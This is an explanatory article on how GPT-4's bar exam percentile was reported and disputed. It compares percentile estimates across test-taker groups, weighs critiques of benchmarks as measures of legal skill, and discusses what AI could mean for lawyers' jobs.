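The day after the launch, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy said GPT-4 showed "a remarkable growth in ability in a very short period of time", whereas Siri and Alexa had never reached their potential in nearly a decade. A month later, Arredondo told Stanford Law School that language models were "advancing at a breathtaking rate", and gave the two percentiles as a "vivid illustration". He thought the gains came mainly from the models' scale, not from extra training on legal text.

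In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He made the argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of Situational Awareness, his essay series on the future of AI. As part of his evidence, he wrote that the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had often taken AI "from well below median human performance to the top of the human range". He was writing about standardized tests in general, but no test in OpenAI's table fits that description better than the bar exam.

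Still, Aschenbrenner made that comparison in parentheses, and his forecast doesn't depend on it. He relied mostly on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. He estimated that it grew between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and would grow about another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027. He also cited test scores that don't rank models against people. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models' scores rose from about 5% to 50% in roughly a year.

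*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, also compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to show rapid progress, but used calculus as its example. GPT-3.5 had scored below most people and GPT-4 around the median. On one calculus exam, GPT-4 got a 4 out of 5 and ChatGPT had got a 1, according to Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*. This example is less dramatic than the bar exam but supports the same conclusion.

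### How big was the jump?

GPT-4 scored about 85 points more than ChatGPT, and that gap is the same whoever else took the exam. Almost half of it, 41 points, came from the multiple-choice section (MBE), where accuracy rose from 49% to 76%, a large improvement that doesn't depend on how the essays were graded.

The percentile gain does depend on the comparison group. Martínez estimated ranks for both models, so his figures show how much the same 85 points are worth in each group:

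| Compared with | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figures | ~10th | ~90th | 80 |
| February takers (Illinois) | ~2nd | ~90th | 88 |
| July takers (Illinois) | ~1st | ~68th | 67 |
| First-time takers | ~2nd | ~62nd | 60 |
| First-time takers who passed | 0th | ~45th | 45 |

By placing ChatGPT at the 10th percentile instead of the 2nd, OpenAI made the older model look better than it was and the improvement look smaller. Measured against first-time takers, the gain falls to 60 percentile points, which is still large.

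Percentiles are also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because people's scores bunch up in the middle and the same 85-point gain raises a model's percentile more there. On the bell curve that Martínez assumed for first-time takers, going from 213 points to 298 raises the percentile by 60 points. Going from GPT-4's 298 to 383 would raise it by only about 38, because hardly anyone scores that high, and going from 128 to 213 would raise it by less than two, because almost everyone would still score higher.

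ChatGPT happened to score just below nearly all the human candidates, and GPT-4 scored above most of them. This helps in comparing AI with people, but it is less useful for measuring how quickly AI is improving.

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were quite different on other exams. OpenAI's figures show that it rose 48 percentile points on the LSAT. (Martínez gives 40, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had scored in the 40th percentile.) It rose 36 points on the verbal part of the GRE and didn't improve on GRE Writing. It also did no better than GPT-3.5 on two AP English exams, as Semafor pointed out at the time. So the bar exam was an unusually favourable example, even with the corrected figures, and anyone who took it as typical would have overestimated how much GPT-4 had improved.

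### How long did the improvement take?

Writers also used different lengths of time to describe how fast GPT had improved. The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that an earlier GPT had been at the 50% mark "two months ago", which was roughly the time between two papers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before GPT-4, but the first GPT-3.5 model came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Aschenbrenner used the one-year gap and noted that OpenAI had finished the main stage of GPT-4's training in 2022.

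A year seems the fairest of these figures. The two-month figure mostly reflects when OpenAI let outsiders test its models, and different release dates could have made progress look faster or slower.

The Illinois Institute of Technology announced that GPT models had gone from "zero percent" on the MBE to nearly 76% in roughly four years. The starting point is misleading. GPT-2, the oldest model, couldn't process the questions consistently, so Katz and colleagues listed its score as "N/A". Two of the other early models scored slightly below the 25% that guessing would give, and a third got only 8.5%. The first to beat guessing was a version of GPT-3, with 34%, and the rise from there to nearly 76% is still impressive.

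### Did anyone say that AI would replace lawyers?

Few of those who publicised the result made that argument outright. The Volokh Conspiracy filed a short post, *ChatGPT-4 Aces the Bar Exam*, under "When Will They Replace Humans?", but the post was almost entirely the paper's abstract. In a longer post, the blog asked readers to think carefully about the future of legal services and what law schools were teaching. *The Late Show* joked about robo-lawyers advertising for slip-and-fall clients.

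People and institutions connected to the study used some of the strongest language. The Illinois Institute of Technology said GPT-4 had proved that AI could do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Arredondo said the model heralded "nothing short of a new age in the practice of law", as Bob Ambrogi reported for LawNext. Karen Sloan wrote in a news story that GPT-4's score was enough for admission to practise law in most states.

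GPT-4's score was high enough to pass the bar exam, but states require more than a passing score to license a lawyer. A typical candidate has spent seven years at college and law school before taking the exam, and many states also require a separate test on professional ethics. States have these requirements partly because they don't consider the bar exam alone enough to show that someone is ready to advise clients.

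Arredondo was more careful when he spoke to Stanford Law School in April 2023. He said GPT-4 alone wasn't good enough for professional use, and that Casetext's product, CoCounsel, was "not a robot lawyer" and still needed a lawyer to oversee it. Casetext had a commercial reason to reassure lawyers, who were its customers, but the way CoCounsel worked was consistent with what he said. It reviewed documents, drafted research memos and helped lawyers prepare to question witnesses, and lawyers decided what to do with the results.

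### What Katz thought the result meant

A week before GPT-4's launch, Katz predicted in the Illinois Institute of Technology's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers* (2023) that a GPT model would soon pass the bar exam, but said that there had to be a "human in the loop". He said a lawyer with AI "has a jetpack now" and compared AI with the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, whose users are still responsible for their work.

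He didn't change his mind when GPT-4 passed. "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se," he said in Stephanie Wilkins's article *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. For him, the exam was an easy way for people to see that AI could do some of lawyers' tasks "marginally better".

That is hard to square with another quotation. In Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*, Katz calls the exam "especially important" because it demonstrates skills that lawyers need "in the real world". Bucerius, in Hamburg, is another of his institutions. The Illinois announcement has a very similar quotation in which he calls the exam merely "interesting" and doesn't mention real-world skills, so a press office may have edited one of them. (Bucerius also put GPT-4 in the top 15% of test takers, not the top 10%.)

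Katz mainly hoped that AI would make lawyers cheaper. He said in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *AI-Enabled* that there is "a lot of unmet legal need" and that lawyers are too expensive partly because they lack a "force multiplier", something that lets each of them do much more work. In the published paper, Katz and his colleagues wrote that this force multiplier "is finally here", but repeated that people should check its output.

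People who can't afford a lawyer have no lawyer to check the output. They benefit from Katz's version only if law firms pass on the savings. Otherwise they might use a chatbot on their own, and Martínez warned that inflated claims about AI could lead people to represent themselves badly. Some of the lawyers and other experts in Courthouse News' *An AI bot has passed the bar exam. What happens next?* hoped that AI would help people with low incomes, while others feared that it would widen the gap between rich and poor.

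### Is the bar exam a good test of legal work?

Even people at CodeX, Katz's own research centre, wondered what the exam results meant. Ma and Mandal (2023) called this question "The Big So What" in their CodeX article *Overcoming Turing*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already given a sceptical answer in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay they published in AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4's launch. They worried first that GPT-4 had memorized answers. Its training data ended in September 2021, and it could regularly solve easy problems on a programming contest site from before 5 September that year but none from after 12 September. They acknowledged in a footnote that the bar exam was probably an exception, since OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have run a fresh test.

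Their other objection, which applies even if GPT-4 had never seen the questions, is that bar exam questions resemble one another much more than they resemble lawyers' work. A model that has read thousands of old questions can therefore do well on new ones with fairly shallow reasoning. The exam also rewards knowledge of the law, which is "precisely the thing that language models are good at", and gives much less weight to practical skills. A human candidate with the same score has probably picked up some of those skills, but a model may not have.

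Martínez added that the UBE tests general legal principles, whereas a practising lawyer has to know the law of a particular state. Human candidates take the exam without books, but GPT-4 had absorbed so much text that it was effectively taking an open-book exam. Andreas Oranje (2023), who manages NCBE's tests, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 didn't get a perfect score. He asked whether it shouldn't know every answer, given its access to all that expertise.

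The scores suggest that the bar exam tests more than recall. Both models were trained on an enormous amount of text, yet ChatGPT got half the MBE questions wrong and GPT-4 missed a quarter. If looking up the rule were enough, both should have done better. Candidates also have to work out which rule applies to a messy set of facts, and GPT-4 was much better at that than ChatGPT.

The performance test is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its two tasks dated from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended, and supplied their own law, so GPT-4 couldn't succeed by remembering the real rules. Katz and colleagues still gave its answers passing grades and found that they largely avoided citing real law that didn't apply.

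This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a model that is asked about a new court decision and has little information to use. They are right if the model has to answer from memory, but a lawyer can give it the decision to read, just as the examiners supplied the documents for the performance test.

Two tasks aren't much evidence, though. The authors graded both tasks themselves and split each memo into separate questions, which removed some of the planning. The documents were also short. Each task totaled a little over 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), while a real lawsuit can involve thousands of documents.

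Martínez drew the opposite lesson from the written half. He told the New York State Bar Association that GPT-4 did worst relative to practising lawyers on the essays, and that essays were closer to what lawyers do every day. But that comparison relies on his 15th-percentile estimate, his least reliable figure, and lawyers don't usually write timed essays from memory. The performance test is the part of the exam closest to real work, and GPT-4 did no worse on it than on the essays.

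### What would it mean for legal jobs?

Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". They pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing. The legal profession could survive while firms hired far fewer new graduates. Law firm partners were already asking Arredondo how they would train junior lawyers if AI did much of the work that juniors learn from.

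Whether AI reduces the number of lawyers also depends on how many more people would hire one at a lower price. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to draft a will. A firm with the same number of clients would need half as many lawyer hours for wills, but if lower prices tripled its clients, it would need 50% more hours than before. Katz's belief that there is a large unmet need for legal help is a reason to expect some growth in demand, but exam scores don't measure how large that growth would be.

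Regulation could also slow changes to lawyers' jobs, even if AI improves extremely fast. Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to automate essentially all remote work within a few years, but he thought that regulation or "societal choices" could easily delay its spread in law and medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their actual work, instead of comparing a person with a bot. Such studies would be much better evidence about jobs than either the 90th or the 62nd percentile figure.

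### Newer models

Martínez's percentiles are for a model from March 2023, so they don't show the limits of current models. They don't even show the most that GPT-4 could do. Katz and colleagues described their test as the "lower end" of what was technically possible because they had used so little prompting, and Martínez got a higher MBE score by adding worked examples.

A percentile also stops being useful as models improve, since a model already in the 90th can gain at most ten more points. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) uses a measure without that ceiling. It measures how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it half the time, using software tasks. GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 36 seconds and GPT-4 about four minutes. Newer models then made almost no progress for a year. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour, roughly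 14 times as long as GPT-4's.

In 2024, during the quiet period, Aschenbrenner complained that some people were already saying AI progress had stalled. They would have been wrong within months, which is a good reason not to treat GPT-4's weak essays as evidence of a lasting limit on what AI can do in law.

The software figures don't show how quickly AI is improving at legal work, which is harder to test. In *benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter cites a review in which Kapoor and colleagues found that the legal abilities likely to matter most are also the hardest to measure. A program can mark 200 multiple-choice answers almost instantly, but a lawyer may not find out whether a contract protects a client until somebody breaks it.
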